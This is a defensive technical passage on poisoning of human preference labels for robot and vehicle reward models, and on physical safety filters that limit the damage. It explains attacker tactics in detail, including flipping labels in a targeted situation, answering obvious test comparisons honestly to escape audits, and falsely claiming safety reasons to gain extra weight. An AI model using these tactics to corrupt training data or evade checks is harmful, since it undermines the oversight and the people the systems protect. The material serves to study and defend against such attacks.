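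Putting more test comparisons in hazardous scenes helps, but the comparisons with a clear right answer are also the easiest to recognise as tests, so a careful attacker can answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

A different weakness of repeated questions is that they miss attackers who answer consistently. If software shows each rater some pairs again a few days later, with the left and right clips swapped, someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves half the time, and an honest rater with a 10% error rate will do so 18% of the time. An attacker who always picks the clip where the vehicle keeps driving will never contradict themselves, so a developer who kept the most consistent raters would keep the attacker.

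A written reason is harder to fake than a bare preference because it usually contains a factual claim, such as "the pedestrian had already crossed", that an auditor can check against the video. Writing one takes longer than the three to five seconds that a comparison took in 2017, so it makes sense to ask for a reason only when a rater rejects the more cautious option, and in a random sample of other cases.

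The reasons users give for a preference can also change how much its label counts. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with real users and a simulated racing car. Users compared pairs of clips and could say they had rejected one for safety reasons, such as the car driving onto the grass. One version of the scheme stores an ordinary preference as 0.75 and a preference with a safety reason as 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, while training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap. Using the reasons made the car safer in the ways users had named, but sometimes worsened its performance or made it less safe in other ways.

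Raters who lie can also get the extra weight by claiming a safety reason. If the reward model gives yielding a probability of 0.9, a false label for driving on narrows the gap between the two with a push of 0.65 when the rater gives no safety reason, and 0.90 when the rater claims that yielding was unsafe. A developer who uses such weights should check the safety reasons first.

### Keeping records that reveal tampering

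Each stored answer should include a rater identifier, the exact clips in the order they appeared, the version of the instructions and the time. The rater's device can add a digital signature, a code computed from the record with a secret key. If anyone later edits the record, the signature will no longer match.

A signature doesn't show that the rater was honest, and malware on the rater's device could change the answer before signing it. Signatures also wouldn't stop Entezami and Naseh's corrupted training tool, which could read genuine labels and reverse them in memory. An engineer can detect this reversal by using separate software to compare the finished reward model with the signed labels, one situation at a time. If the crosswalk labels had been reversed, the model's predictions would differ from about 90% of the signed crosswalk labels, even if its overall accuracy had barely changed.

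Linking people's names to their opinions creates a privacy risk and may discourage honest dissent. Storing a code number with each label, and keeping the list of names elsewhere, reduces both problems.

### Screening the labels

Wu and colleagues tried four standard defences against their label flips:

- Spectral outlier removal looks for comparisons that stand out statistically from the rest, and deletes them before training.
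- High-loss removal trains a reward model, deletes the labels that fit it worst and trains again.
- Meta-Sift repeatedly trains and evaluates models to find a subset of the data that appears clean.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, which limits the influence of any single one, and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true labels.

In the simulated robot tasks, spectral and high-loss removal usually made little difference. ALIBI weakened the attacks considerably in Hopper and Walker but not in Reacher. Wu and colleagues don't explain why, so an engineer can't predict from these results whether ALIBI would help on a new task. With 10% of the labels poisoned, the attacks remained fairly successful against every defence.

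In the Atari games, ALIBI again did best, high-loss removal usually came close, and spectral removal was generally ineffective. Wu and colleagues don't discuss Meta-Sift's results on the control tasks separately. They conclude that no defence was consistently effective. ALIBI's clearest success was on product ratings, where it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% when 10% of the labels were flipped. On the language dataset it had no effect, even when only 0.3% of the labels were flipped.

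These tests favoured the defenders in some ways. High-loss removal deleted 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker could flip, but a real defender wouldn't know how many the attacker could flip. On the control tasks, the attacker simply flipped the comparisons whose losing trajectory was most similar to the one it wanted to promote, and made no attempt to evade the defences.

The crosswalk example shows why high-loss removal works poorly. The 169 flipped labels that make a car with a progress bonus of 1.0 drive on bring the totals to 731 labels for yielding and 269 for driving on. The loss is then 0.31 for each yielding label and 1.31 for each driving-on label. Because the 169 false labels have the same loss as the 100 honest labels for driving on, a filter can't remove all the false ones without also removing the honest ones. If the attacker flips 600 labels instead, the honest labels for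 yielding have the higher loss, so the filter removes them.

A better screen compares groups of labels. Suppose trusted people redo 100 of the crosswalk comparisons and favour yielding in 90, while the database records 73%. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so this small audit would probably expose the attack even though no single label looks suspicious. An attacker who can flip only a few labels has to concentrate them in one kind of situation, which makes the difference large enough to detect. The audit fails if nobody checks that situation or if the trusted people share the original raters' mistake.

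### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods handle suspicious labels during training instead of deleting them beforehand. The best known, RIME (2024), keeps a label if it is close to the reward model's prediction and reverses it if it is very far from the prediction. In the stopped-truck comparison, the correct label had a loss of 0.20 and the reversed one a loss of 1.70, so a threshold between the two would keep the first and correct the second. RIME performed well with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random.

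However, people tend to get close calls wrong, or to miss a small object that decides the matter, rather than make mistakes at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They labelled pairs of simulated trajectories by true reward, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels according to various rules, and trained policies on the results. The table gives the average return over five runs (higher is better) for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run.

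| Which labels were wrong | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar trajectories | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs on which the reward model was least certain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mix of similar and uncertain pairs | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Pairs chosen to evade RIME's filter | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the robot learned almost nothing under three of the rules. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences between the rules mean little. RIME has trouble with uncertain pairs because a reward model that gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred assigns the same loss, 0.69, to a right label and a wrong one.

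Patterned errors were not always worse than random ones. When Li and colleagues flipped labels on pairs with very different motor torques, the Walker robot performed better than with random errors at every error rate. They suggest that RIME could learn to recognise the pattern. Walker also performed well with the errors designed to evade the filter.

They then compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods that don't try to remove errors. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the tests with a four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME was clearly worse than its rivals only on HalfCheetah, where some methods without denoising beat it. Denoising can therefore make results worse, though these figures don't show that it usually does. SURF often did worst, perhaps because it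 uses its own reward model to create extra labels, which can multiply the original mistakes.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes SARA, a newer method that does not rely on individual comparisons. It breaks up the pairs and puts all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the rejected ones in another. A neural network learns to summarise random halves of each set, so that two halves of the preferred set get similar summaries and preferred and rejected halves get different ones. A new trajectory's reward is its similarity to the summary of the whole preferred set. A few wrong labels have little effect because the mislabelled trajectories have little in common with the rest of their set.

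Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on existing datasets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs, flipping up to 40% of the labels at random. On one Hopper dataset, SARA's score fell from 85 with no flips to 83 with 20% flipped, while the score of Preference Transformer, a Bradley–Terry reward model, fell from 74 to 50. SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate. On another Hopper dataset with no added flips, though, SARA scored 80 and a competing method scored 108. With 40% of labels flipped, every method got worse on at least some datasets. They also tried dropping up to 30% of the comparisons with the highest loss when training Preference Transformer, but this raised its average score by only 0.6 points.

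Nobody has shown that SARA resists targeted flips. Its strength is that it plays down unusual members of the preferred set, but this could cause problems on the road. Emergency stops are rare among preferred driving and look unlike the rest of it, so SARA might give them a low reward even when they prevent a crash. This is a guess from how the method works, but an engineer could check it by scoring recorded emergency stops.

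### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Corruption-robust learning aims to limit how far any $K$ false labels can move the result. The October 2026 label-flip defence by Yang and colleagues offers such a limit for direct preference optimisation. It ranks comparisons by the most that flipping each one could do,

$$s_i = \beta \lVert v_i \rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two options' features and $\beta$ scales the effect of every label. Trim-K, the simplest version, deletes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the others. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting push on the policy differs from the push of a full, clean dataset by at most

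$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest influence, and $\delta$ is the largest influence left after trimming. The first fraction bounds the harm from deleting uncorrupted labels, and the second bounds the harm from flipped labels that remain.

The guarantee requires that the attacker flip no more than $K$ labels and that the policy score options by a weighted sum of features. The developer has to guess $K$. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, but guessing too high deletes more honest data. To turn the limit on the push into a limit on the final policy, Yang and colleagues also assume that training stays within a bounded region around its starting point.

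Even when all this holds, the limit is never smaller than the worst case for ordinary training, because the formula includes that worst case as one of its terms. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, each with an influence of 1, and $K$ is 400. The formula gives a limit of about 0.012, whereas without trimming, 400 flips could change the push by at most 0.004. Trim-K may still help in practice, because the real harm from deleting labels can be much smaller than the limit, but the guarantee isn't a reason to choose it.

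In tests on language data with 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K cut a measure of distance from the cleanly trained policy from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons. Against an attacker aiming for a particular policy, Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which reduced the distance by only 9% compared with the penalty alone. In smaller attacks, the defence itself could do more harm than the flipped labels.

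Trim-K wouldn't help in the crosswalk example. All 1,000 comparisons there involve the same two motions, so they all have the same influence. If an attacker flips 400 labels so that each motion is preferred in 500 comparisons, deleting 400 comparisons regardless of their labels leaves about 300 favoring each motion, and the reward gap is still about zero.

### When an unusual label is honest

Researchers can count sincere judgements as label noise. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of human preference labels for a pen task with Adroit, a simulated robot hand, and found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task's own reward. They treat these labels as noise and say they limited their method's performance.

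The disagreement seems more likely to come from people judging something the reward doesn't measure, or from clips too short to show which attempt was better, than from people being wrong 60% of the time. If they had been wrong that often, reversing every label would have improved the dataset. The samples may also be small. With 100 pairs, for instance, 55% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Whatever the explanation, a developer who screened these labels against the formula would discard more than half of them and end up with the formula the labels were meant to replace.

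Filtering can also remove the honest labels of a minority. Suppose raters compare passing a cyclist quickly at half a metre with passing more slowly at one metre. The 80% who only drive prefer the close pass, and the 20% who cycle prefer the wide one. The learned reward favours the close pass by 1.39, so a hand-written clearance bonus of 1.5 is enough to make the car choose the wide one. A filter that removes high-loss labels would remove the cyclists' labels first. The gap in learned reward could then grow well beyond 1.5, and the car would choose the close pass despite the bonus.

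Setting suspicious labels aside is therefore safer than deleting them. Someone can then ask the raters for their reasons, send the same clips to new raters, and train the system with and without the disputed labels to see whether its behaviour changes. These checks are slow, so they are practical only for situations where someone could get hurt.

Another option is to learn more than one reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences, while separate policies for every user are too many to validate and leave too few labels to train each one. Their method assigns each user to whichever of a few reward models best explains that user's labels, retrains the models and repeats. In simulations with 30 scripted users, the worst-off 30% were more satisfied on average with three or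 five reward models than with a single pooled one, and this largely held when 16% or 28% of the labels were altered.

Kim and colleagues did not include dishonest users. A group of colluding raters who answered alike could end up with their own reward model. That might be tolerable for an exoskeleton whose wearer bears the consequences, but a car's passengers shouldn't choose how close it passes to a cyclist. For vehicles, grouping raters may be more useful as an audit tool, since it shows which raters consistently disagree with the others. An auditor would still have to find out whether those raters are colluding or disagree because they ride bicycles.

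### Using AI models as raters

Replacing human raters with an AI model would remove some sources of corruption, such as boredom and bribery. Li and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, 46% of the smallest model's labels were wrong, compared with 0.8% of the largest model's. On the harder task of getting a football into a goal with a robot arm, the error rates were 46% and 30%.

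Most of the mistakes involved similar images. On the pole task, this made them fairly harmless, and even the smallest model's labels trained a far better policy than labels with random errors at the same rate. On the football task, no model's labels taught the arm to succeed. The goal sometimes hid the ball, which would have misled a person too. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, and all three models are well behind today's best. But newer models still miss important events. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, missed most of the setbacks in Liang and colleagues' robot videos.

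Switching to AI labels also concentrates the risk. When one model supplies every label, its blind spots affect the whole dataset, and a majority vote among five copies of it would mostly repeat the same mistakes. An attacker can also tamper with the prompt or the model instead of recruiting raters.

Using an AI model as a second opinion is safer. Suppose a model matches expert judgement 82% of the time, as GPT-5 did on the DriveCritic pairs, and its errors are spread evenly across situations. If it checked all 100,000 labels after an attacker had flipped 400 at the crosswalk, its answers would differ from about 18,000 of them. Only 328 of those would be flipped labels, so reviewing them one by one would waste time. Sorted by situation, however, the mismatches would cover 44% of the crosswalk labels and 18% of the others. The developer could then have trusted people redo the crosswalk comparisons.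 The check is useless if the same AI model supplied the original labels, because it would mostly repeat its earlier answers.

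## Setting physical limits that do not depend on the reward

Voting, audits and robust training all leave some chance that false labels will change the reward. Engineers can limit the damage by adding a check, based only on physical quantities such as speed, force and distance, between the policy and the motors. A speed limiter on a delivery van works this way, holding the van to 90 km/h regardless of why the driver tries to go faster. A corrupted reward can change which action the policy selects, but it doesn't affect whether the check allows that action in a given situation.

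The simplest limits act closest to the motors and need the least information. A torque cap needs only a sensor in the joint, whereas a rule about red lights needs software that can find the light, identify its colour and work out which lane it applies to. Limits further from the motors can prevent more kinds of harm and interfere less with useful work, but they have more ways to fail.

### Force and speed limits for a robot arm

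The main reference for contact between industrial robots and people is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Its successor for this purpose, ISO 10218-2:2025, kept the same contact limits, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass $m_R$, the struck body part has effective mass $m_H$, and the flesh has stiffness $k$. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the collision has turned kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$ into spring energy of $F^2/2k$, where $v$ is the closing speed before impact and $F$ is the peak force. Setting the two equal gives

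$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) has 23.9 kg of moving parts and carries no load. Under ISO/TS 15066, $m_R$ is half the moving mass plus any load, which is 11.95 kg for this arm. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for a person's chest as 40 kg for $m_H$ and 25 N/mm for $k$. With these values, $\mu$ is 9.2 kg, and the peak force in newtons is about 480 times the speed in metres per second.

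*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives a chest limit of 140 N for sustained pressure and 280 N for a brief impact. If a policy trained on a corrupted reward reaches past people at 1 m/s, a collision would produce 480 N. A monitor that limits the arm to 0.58 m/s keeps the force to 280 N, whatever speed the policy commands. But $v$ is the closing speed, so a person moving towards the arm still adds to the force.

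The formula also assumes the person can recoil. If someone's back is against a wall, $m_H$ is effectively infinite, and an impact at the same 0.58 m/s produces 319 N. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation wherever the robot could trap a person, which lowers the cap to 0.51 m/s. The motors may keep pushing after the impact, so the arm needs a torque cap as well. If the gripper is 0.8 m from a joint, pressing with 140 N takes 112 N·m at that joint, on top of the torque that holds up the arm. The controller can cut power when the joint's torque exceeds the sum of the two.

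A modest force can still injure someone if it is concentrated on a small area, so the specification also limits pressure. Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding*, tested this with a Yaskawa arm striking a dummy shoulder. The calculated speed limits were 0.52 m/s for force and 0.42 m/s for pressure. In the test, a hard edge on the arm's elbow exceeded the pressure limit at 0.07 m/s, so the highest acceptable speed was 0.06 m/s. Five millimetres of neoprene raised it to 0.72 m/s. The unpadded forearm, which is rounder, could move at 0.75 m/s, faster than the calculation allowed. A developer should therefore measure the finished robot with its real gripper rather than rely on the calculation.

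Sensors can also make a higher speed acceptable. In a clamping test from the 2022 study *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, a touch-sensitive skin wired to the robot's emergency stop allowed a speed of 0.45 m/s, where ISO/TS 15066 prescribed 0.13 m/s.

DGUV limits the force on the face to 65 N, with no allowance for brief impacts, and says the layout should keep the robot away from people's heads altogether, which calls for a monitored limit on the arm's position. With DGUV's stiffness of 75 N/mm and a head that can't move back, the arm in the example would reach 65 N at only 0.07 m/s. Yet the final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The same calculation gives 237 N at that speed, so 0.25 m/s is a poor general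 limit for an arm that can reach someone's face.

A force or speed cap counts as protection only if the robot's safety controller enforces it. DGUV tells testers to ignore any limit that is not a designated safety function and to assume the worst the robot could do. Testers therefore do not count a policy's history of gentle movement as protection, which is the right rule when the policy learned to move gently from labels that might be false.

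The limits are less certain than the arithmetic. DGUV traces the pressure values to pain tests on 100 people and the force values to a review of 180 published sources. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 people with impacts and pinching. It calls the existing limits preliminary and proposes replacements.

### Keeping a distance and braking in time

Instead of making contact gentle, a robot can stop before it happens. In separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the arm when that distance gets too short. *Safe physical HRI* combines the two approaches. Its arm starts slowing when a person is 0.73 m away, so that it is down to 0.42 m/s, a speed at which contact is acceptable, before they could touch. To stop completely from 0.42 m/s before contact, it would need 0.60 m. (The required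 distance is much longer than the arm's own braking distance because the person may be approaching.)

For a car, the distance needed depends mostly on speed. If the car takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a$, it stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², stops in 15 m, covering 5 m before the brakes act and 10 m while braking. At 15 m/s, which is 50% faster, the stopping distance doubles to 30 m, with 7.5 m before the brakes act and 22.5 m while braking.

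An emergency brake compares this distance with the clear road ahead. In the crosswalk example, flipped labels make the policy drive on while a pedestrian crosses. An independent brake would still stop a car travelling at 10 m/s if it detected the pedestrian at least 15 m away. Engineers can also solve the formula for speed to set a cap. If a parked van leaves only 20 m of visible road, the car must stay below 11.9 m/s to be able to stop in that distance.

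### Control barrier functions

An emergency brake does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A safety filter based on a *control barrier function* can intervene earlier and make smaller changes to the action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions*.

The engineer first writes a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state. The safe set is then

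$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, a natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - 0.5v - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 10 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 5 m. The filter allows an action $u$ only if it meets a condition on how fast $h$ changes:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\gamma h$ for some positive constant $\gamma$. The car may use up spare distance quickly when it has plenty, but the allowed rate falls as $h$ approaches zero, and at zero $h$ may not shrink at all.

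Each time the policy proposes an action $u_{\text{prop}}$, the filter picks the nearest allowed one:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

For many machines this is a small quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve in well under a millisecond. For the car it needs no solver. If $u$ is the acceleration, differentiating $h$ turns the condition into a ceiling:

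$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{0.5 + v/5}$$

The table applies this to two policies at 10 m/s with $\gamma$ = 1 per second. The policy trained on clean labels proposes braking at 3 m/s², while the one trained on corrupted labels proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². Accelerations are in m/s², and braking is negative.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | Action after filtering, clean policy | Action after filtering, corrupted policy |
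|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 25 m | 10 m | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 20 m | 5 m | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 15 m | 0 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The two policies behave differently while there is room to spare and identically at the edge of the safe set. (This simple version treats the brakes as immediate and covers the delay with the $0.5v$ margin. A production filter would model the delay itself.)

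The guarantee follows from the condition alone. If $\dot h$ never falls below $-\gamma h$, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

so a machine that starts with $h \ge 0$ keeps $h \ge 0$. The reward appears nowhere in this argument. It can influence $u_{\text{prop}}$, but the constraint contains only the state, the action and a model of how the machine moves. Ames and colleagues state the theorem for any controller that meets the condition and varies smoothly enough. An attacker could flip every label in the dataset without affecting the proof.

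The function $h$ includes speed as well as the distance $d$ because the rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the use of $d$ alone as a case where the filter cannot enforce its constraint even with unlimited actuation. The choice of $h$ also determines what the filter protects, and a car can frighten or obstruct people without leaving this safe set.

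### What the guarantee requires

The filter depends on accurate obstacle positions. If its sensors place an obstacle 2 m too far away, the filter can let the car get 2 m closer than is safe. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from $h$, but no margin helps if the sensors miss an object entirely. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters given exact obstacle positions with filters that used camera images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but the camera-based filters still had high collision rates on grasping and wiping tasks.

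The model of the machine's motion must also be accurate to within a known error. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a test in which a four-legged robot walked across a sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot repeatedly slid out of the safe set, much as it did with no filter. A version that allowed for random disturbances succeeded in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but the test shows that the first filter failed because its assumption about the ground was false.

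At least one available action must always satisfy the condition. In the car example, the condition never requires more than 5 m/s² of braking while $h$ is positive or zero. But on a wet road where the tyres allow only 3 m/s², a car at 10 m/s with $h$ = 0 needs 4 m/s², so no available action satisfies the condition. If that car takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that can certify in advance that such conflicts won't arise, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

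Finally, the policy's commands should reach the motors only through the filter, and the policy should have no access to the filter's settings or software. The people and tools involved in training should not have that access either, since someone who can falsify labels may also be able to raise a speed cap. A filter learned from data needs its own audit, because corrupted data could shift the boundary of its safe set.

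Removing a filter after training can be worse than never having used one. *CBF-RL*, a 2025 study of filters used during training, found that policies trained behind a filter performed well with it but degraded markedly without it. Policies whose reward also penalised unsafe proposals could still reach their goals in a test without the filter. The penalty is a useful second line of defence against corrupted labels, but the filter's hard limit should stay in place.

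### Backup controllers, reachability and shields

The oldest alternative is to switch to a simple backup controller when the machine nears the edge of the safe set. In the car example, the policy would drive freely until 15 m from the obstacle, and the backup would then brake at 5 m/s². Engineers need to verify only the backup and the rule for switching, which is far easier than verifying a neural network. But the backup may prevent an accident without letting the machine finish its task.

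*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) illustrates this with a Franka robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented the spill but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A learned barrier function instead guided the arm to a safer grip. The arm completed the task safely 38% of the time with the last-moment filter and 80% of the time with the barrier function.

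Reachability analysis calculates every state that a machine or person could reach within a given time. If someone's hand can move at 2 m/s and a robot arm needs 0.2 s to stop, the hand could be anywhere within 0.4 m of its current position by the time the arm stops. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) uses this analysis to check a short stretch of the policy's planned motion followed by a complete stop. If the arm and the person could meet while the arm was moving too fast, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. The arm always has a verified stop available, so the safety argument holds at every step. However, the calculation includes movements the person could make but almost certainly won't, which can make the robot stop more often than necessary.

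*Shielding* is a looser term for any method that checks a proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it is unsafe. Model-predictive shielding, for example, simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and rejects the action if the backup could no longer keep the machine safe. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### What filters have achieved on learned policies

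Römer and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm with policies learned from demonstrations. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from someone's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 30 times. The energy limit for contact was 0.265 joules for a hand that could move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for feeding, where the fork might hit an eye. Every attempt without the filter broke a limit. A violation meant that the arm was moving too fast for a possible contact, whether or not it hit anything.

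Two other tests counted collisions. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) applied a barrier-function filter to a whole arm and anything it was holding, and tested it on a simulated benchmark. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a shield for robot arms working near moving objects.

| Test | Unsafe without the filter | Unsafe with it | Task success without the filter | Task success with it |
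|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | 56% of the time | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% of attempts | 8.8% | Lower | Higher |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 65.6% of attempts | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

The shield in the last row still allowed collisions in more than a quarter of attempts. When only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard was counted, the rate was 13.2% with the shield and 53.9% without it. This is a large improvement, but it is still far from a limit that holds whatever action the policy outputs. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm in cluttered scenes where people interfered, to demonstrate that it works in real time.

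The effect on performance varies much more than the table shows. Römer and colleagues' filter slows the arm along its planned path, so the policy still receives scenes like those in its training data. When they tried a barrier-function filter on the sorting task, it pushed the arm off its path into positions the policy had never learned to handle, and success was 43% instead of 80%. But Wilkinson and colleagues' barrier function raised task success. Pushing the arm off its path is apparently not always harmful, so a developer has to test each combination of filter and policy.

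Some of the drop in task completion can come from the software around the safety filter. In Römer and colleagues' simulations, a standard controller with no protection completed 91% of tasks. The filter's software completed 70% even when it was not allowed to intervene, mostly because it translated the policy's commands into joint movements less precisely. Turning the protection on changed that figure very little, so comparing only the last two results would miss the drop from 91%.

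A filter designed only to avoid failure can also prevent a robot from completing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot jumping a 25 cm gap. A filter that only prevented failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One that also required the robot to land safely and stay safe afterwards succeeded far more often in simulation and worked on the real robot.

None of these filters was tested with a policy trained on poisoned preferences. The mathematics is the same for a clumsy policy and a corrupted one, but a policy that trains against an imperfect filter may learn which unsafe actions it fails to block. The collision rates above may therefore underestimate the risk for a system whose reward favours the dangerous action.

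### Rules that check whole plans

Vehicles need rules about other road users as well as physics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of them at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that others won't hit it. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

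$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

The rear and front cars travel at $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time, then brakes at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{front}}$. The final symbol means that a negative result counts as zero.

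With a stationary car ahead and no acceleration during the response time, this reduces to the stopping distance, which is 15 m from 10 m/s. But a policy with a corrupted reward might accelerate during that half second. If it can do so at 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to 18.6 m, or to 35.1 m from 15 m/s. An emergency brake set to act at 15 m would be too late in that worst case.

When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires the rear car to limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake until the distance is safe again. With several cars nearby, it applies the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule will never hit the car in front if that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 study, checked the proof for motion along the lane with a computer theorem prover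 and produced code that the proof also covers.

The assumption about how hard the front car can brake is a compromise. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front one can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 21.0 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, that gap is about 2.8 m too short. Assuming it could stop instantly would remove this risk but require 35.1 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Compared with a barrier function, RSS is easier to explain to a court and covers matters such as right of way, but its guarantee depends on what other drivers do.

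Aurora, whose trucks rank proposed plans with a learned reward, calls its hand-written rules invariants. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, by the company's chief executive (Urmson, 2024), gives the example that the truck must stop at red lights. Bagnell says the company applies limits at two stages. The component that proposes plans leaves out any that the truck could not physically drive. The ranking stage enforces more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Many invariants cover events too rare for good data, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway.

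Invariants protect against a corrupted reward only if no score can override them. If the ranking stage removes every plan that breaks an invariant, false labels can't bring one back, but if it only subtracts a large penalty, a badly inflated reward might outweigh the penalty. Bagnell does not say which method Aurora uses for each invariant, so an assessor should ask. The invariants also depend on perception, as Bagnell acknowledges, since software can enforce "don't depart the roadway" only if it can identify the roadway.

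Waymo runs a separate validation layer on board that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. In an August 2026 post, Waymo says this layer is AI-based and checks plans against physics-based constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. The layer is harder to assess than a formula for stopping distance because reinforcement learning needs its own reward, and Waymo doesn't say where that reward comes from or which checks are fixed calculations.

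Waymo describes the layer as independent, but it may share some of the driving software's mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo explained that the model behind its driving software generates both trajectories and signals for validating them. If that model gets a pedestrian's position wrong, the plan and the check could both be wrong. That month, Waymo also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. If the layer was already running on those cars, it failed to block a clear breach of traffic law. Waymo's posts don't report how often the layer rejects plans, how many unsafe plans it misses, or which sensors and models it shares with the driving software, all of which an assessor would need to know.

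## Judging what a corrupted reward can still do within the limits

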